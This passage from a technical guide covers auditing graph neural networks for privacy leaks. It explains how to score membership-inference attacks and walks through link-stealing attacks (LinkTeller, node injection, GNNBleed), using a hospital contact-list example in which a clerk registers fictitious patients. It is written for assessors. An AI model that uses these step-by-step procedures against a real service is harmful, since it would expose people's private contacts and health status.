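Scores from two-hop tests can't be compared with scores on random pairs. Even two-hop scores from different graphs aren't strictly comparable, because precision depends on the number of two-hop pairs per link. The test also leaves out pairs three or four hops apart, which a four-layer model can still connect. Song and colleagues argue that these pairs are easier to reject because influence fades with distance. That is probably true of a typical pair, but there may be so many that even a small error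 rate produces many false positives.

Finally, only someone who already has the contact list can assemble a two-hop test set, so a real attacker's precision may be quite different from the precision measured on it. An assessor, who has the list, can report precision and recall over all pairs as the main result and give the FPR separately for pairs two hops apart, three hops apart and farther.

### Why membership tests need a low false-positive rate

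Carlini and colleagues argue that membership attacks should be judged by their true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less. They compare two imaginary attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for the rest, while attack B is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but attack B is practically useless, while attack A is a serious breach for those 0.1% of users.

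They found much the same problem in a real attack, the simple one that guesses "member" when the model's loss on a record is low. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and used another 25,000 as non-members. The attack's accuracy was 60%. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most confident, only 48% were members. At an FPR of 0.1%, it found no members. It was much better at recognising non-members, since every image in the 1% with the highest loss was a non-member. Accuracy counts both kinds of success equally, but an insurer looking for HIV patients would care only about finding members.

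AUC has a similar fault. It averages over all false-positive rates, and more than half of its value comes from rates above 50%, where no attacker would want to operate. Carlini and colleagues therefore also recommend plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which makes the low rates visible.

Carlini and colleagues argue against scoring membership inference by precision, the measure used for links, because it depends on how common members are among the people the attacker asks about, which is often unknown. The contractor in the third threat model might ask about Ana alone or about everyone in the region. TPR and FPR don't depend on how common members are, and an assessor can convert them to precision for any particular case. For example, if an attack has a TPR of 5% at an FPR of 0.1%, and one in a hundred of the people asked about is a member, then about a third of the people it flags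 as members will be members.

A hospital may have too few patients to measure an FPR as low as 0.1%. If the office can set aside 500 non-members, 0.1% of them is half a patient. By a common rule of thumb, seeing no false positives among $n$ non-members shows, with 95% confidence, only that the FPR is below about $3/n$, so supporting a claim about 0.1% would take around 3,000 non-members. With fewer, it is more honest to report the TPR at 1% FPR and give the raw counts.

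Running more than one attack also helps. Niu and colleagues compared 15 attacks in 588 scenarios and found that results could depend heavily on which records were in the test. On CIFAR-10, an attack based on a neural network had a slightly higher membership advantage than one that uses only the predicted label (34.5% against 32.8%), but on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more classes, its advantage was clearly lower than the label-only attack's (58.5% against 70.6%).

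### When members and non-members come from different populations

In the membership game described earlier, members and non-members come from the same population. In practice, an assessor may have to use whatever non-members are available. If the office compares January's patients with younger patients from another hospital, the model's loss may differ between the groups because of age alone. The attack would seem to detect membership when it was detecting age.

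Differences between the members and non-members can greatly inflate an attack's score. In one experiment, Even and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration, then tested whether an attack could distinguish those titles from ones issued under Trump from 2025 onward. The AUC was above 0.95. When they used other Biden-era titles as the non-members, it was only about 0.6. In a second experiment, 90% of the members were clean images and 90% of the non-members were noisy ones. The AUC was about 0.72, compared with 0.65 when both groups had the same mix.

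This mistake is common. *FiMMIA* (2025) checked recent text and image benchmarks for membership attacks and found that most had severe distribution shifts, which made them "hardly useful" for evaluating attacks. Of the benchmarks it checked, only LAION-MI was mostly unaffected.

It is best to choose at random, before training, which records to leave out. An assessor working with the office can arrange this, but an outsider who tests a finished model cannot. Even and colleagues show that the usual measures are then sound if the assessor retrains the model many times, once for each record tested. A single training run with many records randomly left out can also work, provided that no one record changes the model much. That condition may need more care with a GNN, because leaving out Ben also removes one of Ana's neighbours.

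If the model already exists and no random split is available, Even and colleagues propose a correction. The assessor trains a classifier to estimate, from the data alone, the probability $\pi(x)$ that a record $x$ comes from the member group, and gives each non-member the weight

$$\frac{\pi(x)}{1-\pi(x)}$$

Non-members that resemble the members then count for more. This lowered the AUC to about 0.6 in the White House experiment and about 0.63 in the image experiment, both close to the result of the fair comparison. But weighting can't work unless the groups overlap. If all the members were adults and all the non-members were children, no weighting would make them comparable. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) instead models how the attack's scores vary among the available non-members, and uses this to estimate the scores non-members would have received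 had they resembled the training data.

### What someone could guess without the model

The simplest baseline for membership inference is a classifier that uses the records but not the model's outputs. *FiMMIA* trains one on basic features of each sample, and its AUC should be about 0.5 if members and non-members come from the same distribution. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) runs a similar check on images: it compares the classes in each group and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. If such a classifier can tell January's patients from the comparison group, the assessor should find better non-members before interpreting the attack's results.

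Another option is to run the whole attack on a "blind" model that never trained on any of the records in question. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this when testing whether a model was trained on a particular dataset. Any success against the blind model must come from differences in the data, so only the extra accuracy against the real model counts as leakage. The clinic's assessor could use a model trained at a different hospital, as long as the two hospitals share no patients.

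For links, the weakest baseline is to name pairs at random, which would be right 0.2% of the time in the example. A precision of 16% is eighty times that. Low precision alone doesn't make a leak harmless, because a list of about 1,480 pairs that includes 238 of the 250 contacts could be valuable to someone who can check them.

But few attackers on a hospital's staff would have to guess at random. If a doctor who guesses from shared weeks on a ward is right 20% of the time and finds as many contacts as the attack does, the attack adds little by itself. Combining the two may still work better than using either alone, so the assessor should test that too.

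The counterpart of a blind model here is one that predicts from each patient's features without a contact list. An influence-based attack on it will find nothing, but a similarity-based attack may still find some links, none of which leaked from the contact list.

### What a credible report should state

- The threat model, and the model and graph used in the test.
- How the assessor chose the linked and unlinked pairs, or the members and non-members, and how many there were of each.
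- How the attack set its threshold, and whether a real attacker could have known enough to do the same.
- For links, precision and recall over all pairs at the real density, with raw counts and the FPR at each hop distance.
- For membership, the TPR at a stated low FPR, with the number of non-members behind it and the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes.
- The same measures for the best guess the attacker could make without the model.
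- How much the results vary when the assessor repeats the test with different patients and a retrained model.

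## Testing for links by changing one record's features

The doctor in the first threat model can resubmit the same patients with altered features. LinkTeller uses the resulting changes in predictions to rank likely contacts.

### The procedure

The attacker begins with $n$ patients of interest, their features, and a guess $\hat d$ at the graph density.

1. Submit all the patients and record the prediction vector for each one.
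2. Multiply every feature of one patient, say Ben, by $1+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a small number. Leave everyone else's features alone and submit the whole list again.
3. For each other patient, subtract the first prediction vector from the second and divide the result by $\Delta$.
4. Take the length of that difference (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). This is Ben's influence on that patient.
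5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every patient.
6. Rank the pairs by influence and label the top $m$ as linked, where

$$m = \hat d \times \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Suppose $\Delta$ is 0.01 and Ana's probability of being a carrier rises from 0.150 to 0.153 when Ben's features change. Her probability of not being a carrier must fall by the same amount. Dividing the two changes by 0.01 gives 0.3 and −0.3, so Ben's influence on Ana is about 0.42. This number means little alone, so the attacker checks whether it is larger than the numbers for other pairs.

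As published, the algorithm fetches the unaltered predictions again for each patient, which takes $2n$ queries. Saving them after the first submission reduces this to the $n+1$ given earlier. Both versions need little computation. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, an attack on 500 nodes took between 11 and 31 seconds.

Multiplying features by $1+\Delta$ is mathematically convenient but can produce unrealistic values in hospital data. An age of 80 becomes 80.8, and a diagnosis coded as 1 becomes 1.01, which a system that checks its inputs would probably reject. Multiplication also leaves zeros unchanged, so a patient whose features are all zero appears to influence nobody. An attacker could avoid both problems by making a change the system accepts, such as adding a diagnosis, and comparing the predictions as before. An assessor should try this before concluding that input checks prevent the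 attack.

### Why influence stops after k hops

LinkTeller relies on the rule that influence in a $k$-layer graph convolutional network stops after $k$ hops. Wu and colleagues prove this first for a single layer. Leaving out the scaling that real networks apply to the table of links, the layer's output is $AXW$, where $A$ is the table of who is linked to whom, $X$ holds everyone's features (one row per patient) and $W$ holds the learned weights. When the attacker alters Ben's features, only Ben's row of $X$ changes. After division by $\Delta$, the change in Ana's output is

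$$A_{\text{Ana,Ben}}\; x_{\text{Ben}}\, W$$

The first factor is 0 if Ana and Ben have no link, which makes the product 0. So with one layer, any influence between two patients proves that they are linked.

For more layers, the proof tracks which rows can differ between the two submissions. At the start, only Ben's row differs. After one layer, the rows of his direct contacts can differ too, and after two, so can the rows of their contacts. Between layers, the network applies a fixed function to each number separately, which can't pass a change from one patient to another. After $k$ layers, therefore, only patients within $k$ hops of Ben can have different predictions. This holds however the attacker altered Ben's features, including by adding a diagnosis.

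The theorem can only rule out a link between two patients. If every patient has ten contacts and few of those contacts overlap, each patient is two hops away from about 90 others, and a two-layer network can carry influence from all of them. An attacker who treated every non-zero influence as a link would be wrong about nine times in ten.

The assessor can also use the theorem to check the test, by measuring the influence between two patients with no chain of contacts between them. In a graph convolutional network, this influence should be exactly zero. If it isn't, either information passes between patients in the model by some other route or the model's predictions vary for reasons unrelated to the edit, and the assessor needs to know which before trusting the ranking.

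### A path of three patients

The earlier chain, in which Ana has met Ben and Ben has met Carla, is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose each patient has one feature, with values of 1 for Ana, 2 for Ben and 4 for Carla. Each layer averages a patient's number with those of their direct contacts, and the weight is 1.

After one layer, Ana's number is 1.5, Ben's is 7/3 and Carla's is 3. Multiplying Ana's feature by $1+\Delta$ raises her number by $\Delta/2$ and Ben's by $\Delta/3$, while Carla's stays at 3. Ana's influence is therefore 1/3 on Ben and 0 on Carla, which correctly indicates that Ana and Carla have no link.

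In the second layer, Ben averages three numbers that have risen by $\Delta/2$, $\Delta/3$ and 0, so his rises by $5\Delta/18$. Carla averages her own unchanged number with Ben's, so hers rises by $\Delta/6$. Ana's influence is now 5/18 on Ben and 1/6 on Carla. Ana now influences Carla even though they aren't linked, so only the ranking of the influence values distinguishes this pair from the linked pair, Ana and Ben.

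Repeating the calculation for the other two patients gives every influence after two layers:

| Patient changed | Feature | Influence on Ana | Influence on Ben | Influence on Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | | 5/18 | 1/6 |
| Ben | 2 | 5/6 | | 5/6 |
| Carla | 4 | 2/3 | 10/9 | |

The influences are in the right order within each row but not across the whole table. Carla is not linked to Ana, but her influence on Ana is 2/3, more than twice Ana's influence on Ben. This is because Carla has the largest feature, and multiplying a larger number by $1+\Delta$ changes it more. The one-layer formula also depends on the size of the feature, since it contains $x_{\text{Ben}}$ as well as the link.

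Every pair has two influences, one in each direction, and the published algorithm doesn't specify how to combine them into one score. Adding them works here, giving Ben and Carla 1.94, Ana and Ben 1.11, and Ana and Carla 0.83. But if Carla's feature were 10 instead of 4, Ana and Carla would score 1.83, higher than Ana and Ben. Dividing each influence by the changed patient's feature would restore the right order in this toy model. No correction this simple is exact for a real model, which has many features and learned weights. An assessor can still try a few ways of rescaling and combining the influences, as long as they choose between them using different patients from those in the final test.

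Wu and colleagues acknowledge that linked pairs may not have the largest influence values, because these also depend on features and weights. They expect training to favour direct links in practice, since a network usually predicts better when it relies on close neighbours. Experiments are needed to test whether this happens reliably enough for an attack.

### What the 2021 experiments found

Wu and colleagues used eight datasets in which the model makes predictions about nodes it did not see in training. Six are the Twitch friendship graphs described earlier, where the model predicts whether a streamer uses explicit language. They trained the model on the Spanish graph and attacked the other five. The other two datasets are PPI, a set of graphs linking proteins that interact, and Flickr, a graph linking images that share properties. In each of the seven attacked datasets, they drew 500 nodes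 at random, ran the attack on every pair of those nodes, and averaged the results over three draws. They also repeated the attack on samples containing only nodes with few links or only nodes with many.

Against two-layer networks, and given the correct graph density, LinkTeller reached 71.8% precision and 78.5% recall on the Russian Twitch graph, and 89.5% and 91.9% on PPI. Picking pairs at random would have given a precision of about 0.4% on the Twitch graph and 0.2% on PPI. Two similarity-based attacks, one comparing predictions and the other comparing the nodes' own features, did not exceed 1.2% precision or recall on either dataset.

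These are strong results, but some of the other figures in the paper rest on very little data. On the Russian graph, LinkTeller had a precision of 100% for nodes with few links when the attacker guessed a quarter of the true density. A sample of these nodes contained only about 20 links, so the 100% figure is based on about six predicted pairs.

The attack did worse on Flickr, whose graph is very sparse. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network had not learned to use the graph well, so its parameters carried less information about links. The score could also be less reliable because a random sample of 500 Flickr nodes contains only about a dozen links, so a few mistakes change it a lot. On PPI, an ordinary neural network that used no links predicted better than the graph network, yet the graph network still exposed about nine links in ten. This is evidence against the idea that a model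 must benefit from its graph to leak it, so an office can't assume that its contact list is safe just because the list adds little to accuracy.

### Guessing the density

To see how much the density guess matters, Wu and colleagues repeated the attack with guesses from a quarter of the correct value to four times as much. For the ordinary random samples, precision and recall (in per cent) were:

| Guessed density | Russian Twitch: precision | Russian Twitch: recall | PPI: precision | PPI: recall |
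|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the true value | 95.1 | 26.0 | 99.5 | 25.9 |
| Half | 87.9 | 48.1 | 99.5 | 51.5 |
| Correct | 71.8 | 78.5 | 89.5 | 91.9 |
| Double | 43.5 | 95.0 | 49.0 | 100.0 |
| Four times | 22.5 | 98.1 | 24.5 | 100.0 |

A low density guess gives a short, reliable list, and a high guess gives a long list that contains nearly every link along with many mistakes. Much of this follows from the number of pairs the attacker names. An attacker who names four times as many pairs as there are links can't have a precision above 25%, however good the ranking is, and one who names a quarter as many can't have a recall above 25%. (Some recall figures are slightly above the 25% and 50% limits because the researchers rounded the true density to one significant digit.) The ranking is good at every guess when measured against those limits. For example, a precision of 22.5% is nine-tenths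 of the 25% maximum.

The best density guess depends on the attacker's goal. A doctor looking for one contact to use against a colleague's patient would guess low, whereas someone trying to reconstruct the whole contact list would guess high and look for other evidence on each pair. It makes sense for an assessor to report results for the full range of guesses, because the row for the correct density applies only to an attacker who knows that density.

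An attacker can also improve the guess of the graph's density. Wu and colleagues suggest taking the density from a similar public graph, or running a link prediction method if part of the graph is known. They also suggest starting with a very low guess and raising it until the attack labels a known contact as linked, which is probably the best option for a hospital. A doctor who remembers two patients sharing a room knows enough to do this, although one pair gives only a rough threshold. If the two room-mates influence each other more than most linked patients do, the doctor would stop too early and miss many contacts.

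### Deeper networks, attention and random sampling

With three layers, patients three hops apart can also influence each other, and the attack must rank more unlinked pairs below the linked ones. In Wu and colleagues' tests with the right density, precision dropped from 71.8% to 45.7% on the Russian graph and from 81.2% to 32.7% on the German graph. Recall fell by similar amounts. They report that performance against a three-layer network "only drops a little", and conclude that the attack works against most practical graph convolutional networks. However, the drop looks small only when measured by AUC, which stayed above 0.9 on both graphs.

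A precision of 32.7% is still about a hundred times what guessing would achieve on the German graph. The extra layer may not account for the whole fall in precision, because the three-layer network also had fewer units per layer and a shorter training run. LinkTeller remained effective in Song and colleagues' tests on four-layer networks. An assessor therefore has to measure how depth affects the attack on the model in question, rather than infer it from the number of layers.

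Attention is a bigger obstacle. A graph attention network computes the weight it gives each neighbour from the features of both nodes, so scaling Ben's features changes both what he contributes to Ana's prediction and how much weight he receives. Because the weights of Ana's neighbours must add up to 1, her other neighbours' weights change too. Influence still can't travel further than the number of layers allows, but its size becomes a much poorer guide to whether two people are directly linked.

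On PPI, Wu and colleagues found that precision fell from 89.5% against a convolutional network to 12.7% against an attention network, where recall was 12.8%. On Flickr, precision and recall were both below 6%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the attention networks had three layers and the convolutional ones had two. Song and colleagues' later tests, described above, showed a smaller drop.

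A low score here is weak evidence that an attention model is safe. Wu and colleagues ran the same algorithm without adapting it, and they argue that an influence calculation designed for attention would do better. In an authorised test, the assessor can read the attention weights directly, which a black-box attacker can't do. If Ben's weight in Ana's prediction is large but LinkTeller misses the link, a better attack might well find it.

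LinkTeller also can't handle models with random outputs. For example, GraphSAGE, a type of GNN, can randomly sample each node's neighbours, so Ana's prediction may change between two submissions even if nobody edits anything. Dividing by a small $\Delta$ then magnifies this noise. With $\Delta$ at 0.01, a random change of 0.002 in a probability looks like an influence of 0.2. Before starting, the assessor should submit the same unaltered list several times to see how much the predictions vary. Averaging repeated submissions or using a larger $\Delta$ may help, but averaging requires more queries and a larger $\Delta$ makes the edit more conspicuous.

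Rounding can hide the effect of an edit. If the office shows probabilities to two decimal places, Ana's change from 0.150 to 0.153 may not be visible. A larger edit might produce a visible change, so rounding alone isn't a reason to skip the test.

### Similarity-based attacks

The similarity attacks that did badly in these experiments come from He and colleagues. They score each pair by the distance between its two prediction vectors. He and colleagues tried eight distance measures, and the best was usually correlation distance, which is small when two vectors rise and fall across the classes in the same way.

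The attacks targeted two-layer graph convolutional networks trained on eight graphs. Three were of scientific papers linked by citations, and five were of molecules linked by chemical interactions. Each test had as many linked pairs as unlinked ones. Using predictions alone, the attack had an AUC of 0.959 on Citeseer, a citation graph, but only 0.635 on ENZYMES, a chemical one. Similarity between predictions probably works well on citation graphs because papers tend to cite others on the same topic, which is what the model predicts. It should work less well in a hospital, where a carrier and a non-carrier may share a room.

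To turn distances into guesses without knowing the density, He and colleagues split the pairs into two clusters and labelled the cluster with the smaller distances as linked. On Citeseer, the attack found 99.1% of the links with a precision of 78.8%. Those figures imply that it also flagged about 27% of the unlinked pairs. At the 0.2% density of the earlier example, the same error rates would put precision below 1%.

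An attacker who knows some of the true links can train a classifier on the predictions for known linked and unlinked pairs. This raised the AUC to between 0.882 and 0.973 across the eight graphs. The attacker in these tests knew half of all the links, although He and colleagues report that the number of training pairs made little difference. An attacker who knows none of the true links can train the classifier on a separate graph, preferably of the same kind. A classifier trained on the citation graph Cora reached an AUC of 0.965 on Citeseer, another citation graph.

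It is less clear how much of this success comes from the model. For an attacker who also had the nodes' features, He and colleagues compared several signals, including the distance between two nodes' features and the distance between the model's predictions for them. Feature distance worked best on six of the eight graphs. On those graphs, an attacker could have done at least as well without querying the model, so the attack's success does not by itself show that the model leaked information.

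He et al. tried to isolate the graph model's contribution by training a second model on the features without the graph. If a link makes two predictions more similar, they should be closer in the graph model than in the second model, and the attacker can use the difference between the two distances as a score. This score was not the best signal on any of the eight graphs. An assessor may still find it useful because it removes some of the similarity that two patients would have even if they had never met.

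Zhang (2024), in *LinkThief*, points out that similarity attacks also overlook links between nodes with different predictions. These may be the most sensitive links in the clinic network, since a doctor would not guess that a carrier and a healthy visitor had been in contact. To find them, LinkThief adds information about the pattern of links around each pair of nodes. This requires part of the private graph and a separate graph to learn from, which is more than most outsiders would have.

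Wu and colleagues also ran both kinds of attack under the conditions that best suit similarity attacks: three citation graphs, links from the training graph, and equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. Given the correct density, comparing predictions had a precision between 78.8% and 90.1%, and LinkTeller had at least 99.5%. The gap was far smaller than on Twitch or PPI.

Part of the gap on Twitch comes from the choice of distance. The Twitch task has only two classes, and correlation distance between vectors with two entries can take only two values. It shows only whether two users fall in the same class, so it can't rank the pairs. The clinic model also has two classes, so an assessor who copied this test would get a similarly poor score for a reason unrelated to privacy. Comparing the carrier probabilities directly avoids this problem. But similarity can also perform poorly when there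 are many labels. On PPI, which has 121, comparing predictions gave a precision of just 0.3%.

### The rights the attack needs

*Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* objects that LinkTeller depends on two strong assumptions. The model's owner must hold the complete graph for the nodes of interest and consult it on every query, and the attacker must be able to query the same set of nodes many times. In the setting the paper treats as more common, users submit a node with whatever neighbours they know about, and the model receives only those.

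Their own attack drops both assumptions. It looks for links in the training graph and queries each node once. In the hardest of its ten versions, the attacker submits Ana and then Ben, each without neighbours, and passes the two predictions to a classifier. The attacker has already trained this classifier on a shadow model built from similar data with known links. In other versions, the attacker knows each node's neighbours up to one or two hops away (except for the link in question), or adds the nodes' features and measures such as the number of shared neighbours.

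The baselines were ordinary link prediction methods that used features, known parts of the graph, or both, but not the model. On DBLP, another dataset, the version with no neighbours beat its baseline by 14.2% in AUC. The versions that combined predictions with other information beat theirs by 6.5% on average. These gains are better evidence of a leak than a high AUC alone.

The source of that leak is uncertain. With no neighbours in the query, the model can't pass any message between Ana and Ben, so the LinkTeller attack can't work. The parameters may have retained something about their link from training. But the model may also simply condense each patient's features into a few numbers that happen to be similar for people who meet. Testing pairs of patients who were not in the training data would help to distinguish these explanations. If the classifier identifies their contacts equally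 well, it has found a general pattern rather than a trace of particular links.

The objection to LinkTeller is fair for services in which users supply the graph. The model then has access only to links the user already has, so LinkTeller would reveal nothing new. The objection is weaker for the clinic network, where the first assumption holds by design because the office looks up the contacts itself so that doctors never see them.

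Limiting the total number of queries may be the wrong approach. To test 200 patients, LinkTeller needs 201 submissions and the single-query attack needs 200, so a cap on the total would slow both about equally. But LinkTeller submits each patient 201 times, while the single-query attack submits each patient only once. Wu and colleagues suggest that a service could limit queries per node for this reason. A limit of ten submissions a month for each patient would seriously hamper the doctor running LinkTeller and leave ordinary use mostly undisturbed, but it would not hinder an attacker who needs each prediction only once.

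## Testing for links when the attacker controls only added nodes

LinkTeller requires an attacker who can edit one patient's features and read another patient's prediction. The clerk in the second threat model can do neither for Ana or Ben, but can register new patients, record contacts for them and read their predictions. Three published attacks rely on nodes that the attacker adds in this way after training: infiltration, node injection link stealing and GNNBleed. *CGP* (Tian, Hu and Ye, 2024) studies attackers whose added nodes poison the graph, which requires a different test.

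### How an added patient can reveal a contact

Suppose the clerk registers two fictitious patients, Dora and Emil, and records a contact between Dora and Ana and another between Emil and Ben. The clerk notes Dora's risk, edits Emil's features and checks Dora's risk again. If Ana and Ben have met, the effect of the edit can pass from Emil to Ben, then to Ana, then to Dora, which is three hops. If Ana and Ben have only met the same third person, the effect has to travel four hops.

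The number of layers therefore determines how much the clerk can learn. In a two-layer network, the edit can't reach Dora, whether or not Ana and Ben have met. In a three-layer network, it reaches her only if they have met, so any change in her risk proves that they have, provided that nothing else in the graph changed and information travels only along links. In a four-layer network, the edit can also reach Dora if Ana and Ben only share a contact, so the clerk has to judge whether they have met from the size or pattern of the change. Song and colleagues ran most of their tests on four-layer networks for this reason.

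This count applies to edits, but adding a patient can have an effect one hop further away because it also changes how many contacts existing patients have. The standard graph convolutional network divides each message by the square roots of the sender's and receiver's numbers of links. When Emil joins the graph, Ben's message to Ana therefore shrinks in the first layer, before Emil's features have travelled past Ben.

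### Infiltration

The infiltration attack of Meng and colleagues adds a node whose features are all zero. In a network that averages the neighbours' numbers, this node still has an effect. If Ben's number is the average of 1, 2 and 4, a new contact with the value 0 lowers it from 7/3 to 7/4. A graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds up the neighbours' numbers, so the total stays at 7. Song and colleagues conclude that infiltration cannot work against a GIN, and report no score for it.

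The argument holds exactly only for the first layer. In that layer the added patient's empty record receives Ben's number, and in the second layer it passes that number back to him. In a toy network that only adds, with Ana at 1, Ben at 2 and Carla at 4, Ben's total after two layers is 16 without the added patient and 18 with it. The missing score is therefore not a sign that a GIN is safe, and an assessor can avoid the problem by giving the added patient some features.

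Song and colleagues also object that Meng and colleagues used two-layer networks to compare nodes at least three hops apart, so the measured influence would always be zero. They add that they had no access to the code. The objection would be right if the attacker only edited features, but infiltration adds a node. In a standard two-layer graph convolutional network, the resulting change in Ben's number of links would be enough to influence Dora.

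Infiltration is still a poor first choice for the clinic. *Node Injection Link Stealing Attack*, by Zari, Parra-Arnau and colleagues, says that infiltration involves training an attack model, assumes that the attacker has part of the graph, and works well on graphs where linked nodes are alike. The clerk has none of the contact list, and patients who share a room may have little else in common.

### Node injection link stealing

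Zari and colleagues' attack needs only one added node, but the attacker must be able to read the model's predictions for the target's possible contacts.

1. Read the predictions for everyone who might have met Ana.
2. Register Dora and record a contact between her and Ana.
3. Read the same predictions again.
4. For each person, add up the absolute changes in the class probabilities, and flag those whose total exceeds a threshold.

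This suits a doctor who can see many patients' predicted risks and register new patients but can't edit existing records. It doesn't suit the clerk, who sees predictions only for the fictitious patients.

Zari and colleagues tested it on graph convolutional networks, mostly with 500 randomly chosen nodes, as in the LinkTeller experiments. These are the precision and recall (in per cent):

| Graph | Layers | Node injection: precision | Node injection: recall | LinkTeller: precision | LinkTeller: recall |
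|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French Twitch | 2 | 99.1 | 99.6 | 84.1 | 78.2 |
| French Twitch | 3 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 50.1 | 46.6 |
| Russian Twitch | 2 | 96.5 | 98.3 | 71.8 | 78.5 |
| Russian Twitch | 3 | 78.8 | 76.4 | 45.7 | 50.0 |

Node injection does better than LinkTeller at equal depth largely because Dora is one hop further than Ana from everyone else. In a two-layer network, Dora's features can affect only Ana and her direct contacts, so the attacker has little else to mistake for a link. LinkTeller edits Ana's own features, which also affects the contacts of her contacts. Dora's features reach those people once the network has three layers, and node injection's scores there are close to LinkTeller's with two. A shallow network is therefore the easiest target for this attack, because it passes information less far.

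The features of the added node matter a great deal. The F1 scores were:

| Features of the added node | French Twitch | Russian Twitch | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Highest value of each feature among nodes predicted to be in other classes | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Copy of a node that the model confidently puts in another class | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Copy of the target node | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
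| All zeros | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| LinkTeller, for comparison | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.32 |

A patient with every diagnosis on the list would probably fail the office's input checks, while a copy of a real carrier would probably pass. The attack loses only some accuracy with the copy, so that is the version to test first. The Flickr comparison is weak evidence for node injection, since the samples contain very few links and LinkTeller's score varied widely between runs.

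All of these scores are best cases, because Zari and colleagues tried many thresholds and kept the one with the highest F1, which an attacker could not do without knowing the true links. In the later version of the paper, they suggest that the attacker could estimate the graph density instead. They also propose a privacy guarantee for an attacker who adds one node with one link.

### GNNBleed's size score

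GNNBleed suits the clerk, who cannot read anything about Ana, Ben or anyone they know. It uses a third fictitious patient, Fay, as a reference point, which Song and colleagues call the anchor.

1. Record contacts between Dora and Ana, between Emil and Ben, and between Fay and Ben.
2. Read Dora's and Fay's predictions.
3. Multiply all of Emil's features by $1+\alpha$. Song and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 0.1 when nobody else was changing the graph.
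4. Read Dora's and Fay's predictions again.

The size-based score divides the change in Dora's prediction by the change in Fay's:

$$\text{score}(\text{Ana},\text{Ben})=\frac{\lVert p'_{\text{Dora}}-p_{\text{Dora}}\rVert}{\lVert p'_{\text{Fay}}-p_{\text{Fay}}\rVert}$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are the predictions before and after the edit, and the bars denote length, as in LinkTeller. Emil and Fay are always two hops apart, so the change in Fay's prediction measures how much attention Ben's record gives to Emil's.

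In the averaging network from the earlier examples, now with four layers, Ana has met Ben and Ben has met Carla. Raising Emil's number by 1 raises Dora's by 0.051 and Fay's by 0.136, which gives a score of 0.38. If the clerk attaches Emil and Fay to Carla instead, the same change raises Dora's number by 0.014 and Fay's by 0.174, which gives a score of 0.08. This lower score is for Ana and Carla, who have never met.

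The anchor is most useful against attention networks. If such a network gives Emil little weight when it updates Ben, the edit barely affects Dora even though Ana and Ben have met. It barely affects Fay either, so the ratio stays roughly the same. The anchor can't correct for the weight the network gives Ben when it updates Ana, so the contact may remain hidden if that weight is close to zero.

Song and colleagues tested the attack on seven graphs (five from Twitch, plus Flickr and LastFM, a network of music listeners) and four types of GNN: convolutional, attention, GraphSAGE and GIN. They used the two-hop test set described earlier for each of 100 random target nodes. The size score had an F1 above 0.8 in every case, and often above 0.9, when the attack flagged exactly as many pairs as there were links. LinkTeller scored about 0.5 against attention networks and the similarity attack from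 He and colleagues scored about 0.2, although both read the target nodes' own predictions.

Without Fay, the anchor, the same attack uses only the change in Dora's prediction. On the German Twitch graph, its AUC was between 0.64 and 0.91 depending on the type of network, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 with the anchor.

Some of the other published AUCs look like copying errors. For three of the four types of network, each similarity attack has the same AUC, to two decimal places, on Flickr as on three of the Twitch graphs, although Flickr has seven classes and Twitch has two. I would not base a decision on those rows, and the AUCs quoted here come from other rows.

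Song and colleagues say that the attacker can reuse the same three nodes for other pairs, but their attacker can only add links, not remove them. If the clerk tests Ben and then attaches Emil to Carla as well, Emil's next edit will still reach Dora through Ben, and Carla will seem to have met Ana even if she hasn't. The assessor should either delete the old contacts between tests or register a new Emil and Fay each time. With new registrations, testing Ana against 500 patients would take 1,001 fictitious patients, enough that the office should notice.

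### Why one threshold doesn't fit every patient

The right score threshold depends on how many contacts the target has. In an averaging network, a patient with two contacts takes a third of their new number from each, while a patient with 49 contacts takes a fiftieth from each. Someone two hops from the first patient can contribute a ninth (a third of a third), which is more than a direct contact contributes to the second. A threshold low enough to detect the second patient's contacts would therefore also flag people with no direct link to the first.

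Song and colleagues found this pattern on LastFM with a convolutional network. Changes were larger around nodes with few links, and the two-hop neighbours of those nodes looked like the direct neighbours of nodes with many links, so they set a separate threshold for each target. If the attacker knows how many links the target has, the method works about equally well for both kinds of node. Precision and recall were both 96.6% for LastFM users with five links or fewer, and 99.2% for those with ten or more.

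The clerk is unlikely to know how many people Ana has met. One way round this is to attach another fictitious patient directly to Ana, measure its score, and use that as the threshold, since it comes from a pair known to be linked. An attacker who knows some of Ana's real contacts can take the lowest of their scores instead. The results on LastFM with a convolutional network, when nobody else was changing the graph, were:

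| What the attacker knows | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The exact number of links | 98% | 98% |
| Only the score of an added node | 99% | 61% |
| The scores of 20% of the target's links | 99% | 65% |
| The scores of 50% of the target's links | 99% | 84% |

Recall rises with the number of known contacts because each one can lower the minimum but never raise it. The second row describes the clerk. Its F1 of about 0.76 is below the 0.8 that Song and colleagues report for attacks that know the number of links, but a clerk who wants to know about one particular contact may care more about the 99% precision. An assessor should report both rows, because the first measures how much the model leaks and the second measures how much of that information this attacker can use.

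Song and colleagues also used thresholds from nodes with similar predictions, reasoning that such nodes probably have similar surroundings. Against attention networks, this raised recall to 92%, with 88% precision. However, the attacker would need to know the links of those other nodes, which the clerk does not.

### When other people change the graph too

The size score assumes that Dora's risk changed because of Emil. In a working hospital, it may have changed because a nurse updated Ana's record in the meantime. Song and colleagues' second score compares the direction of the changes instead, and asks whether Dora's and Fay's predictions move in the same way:

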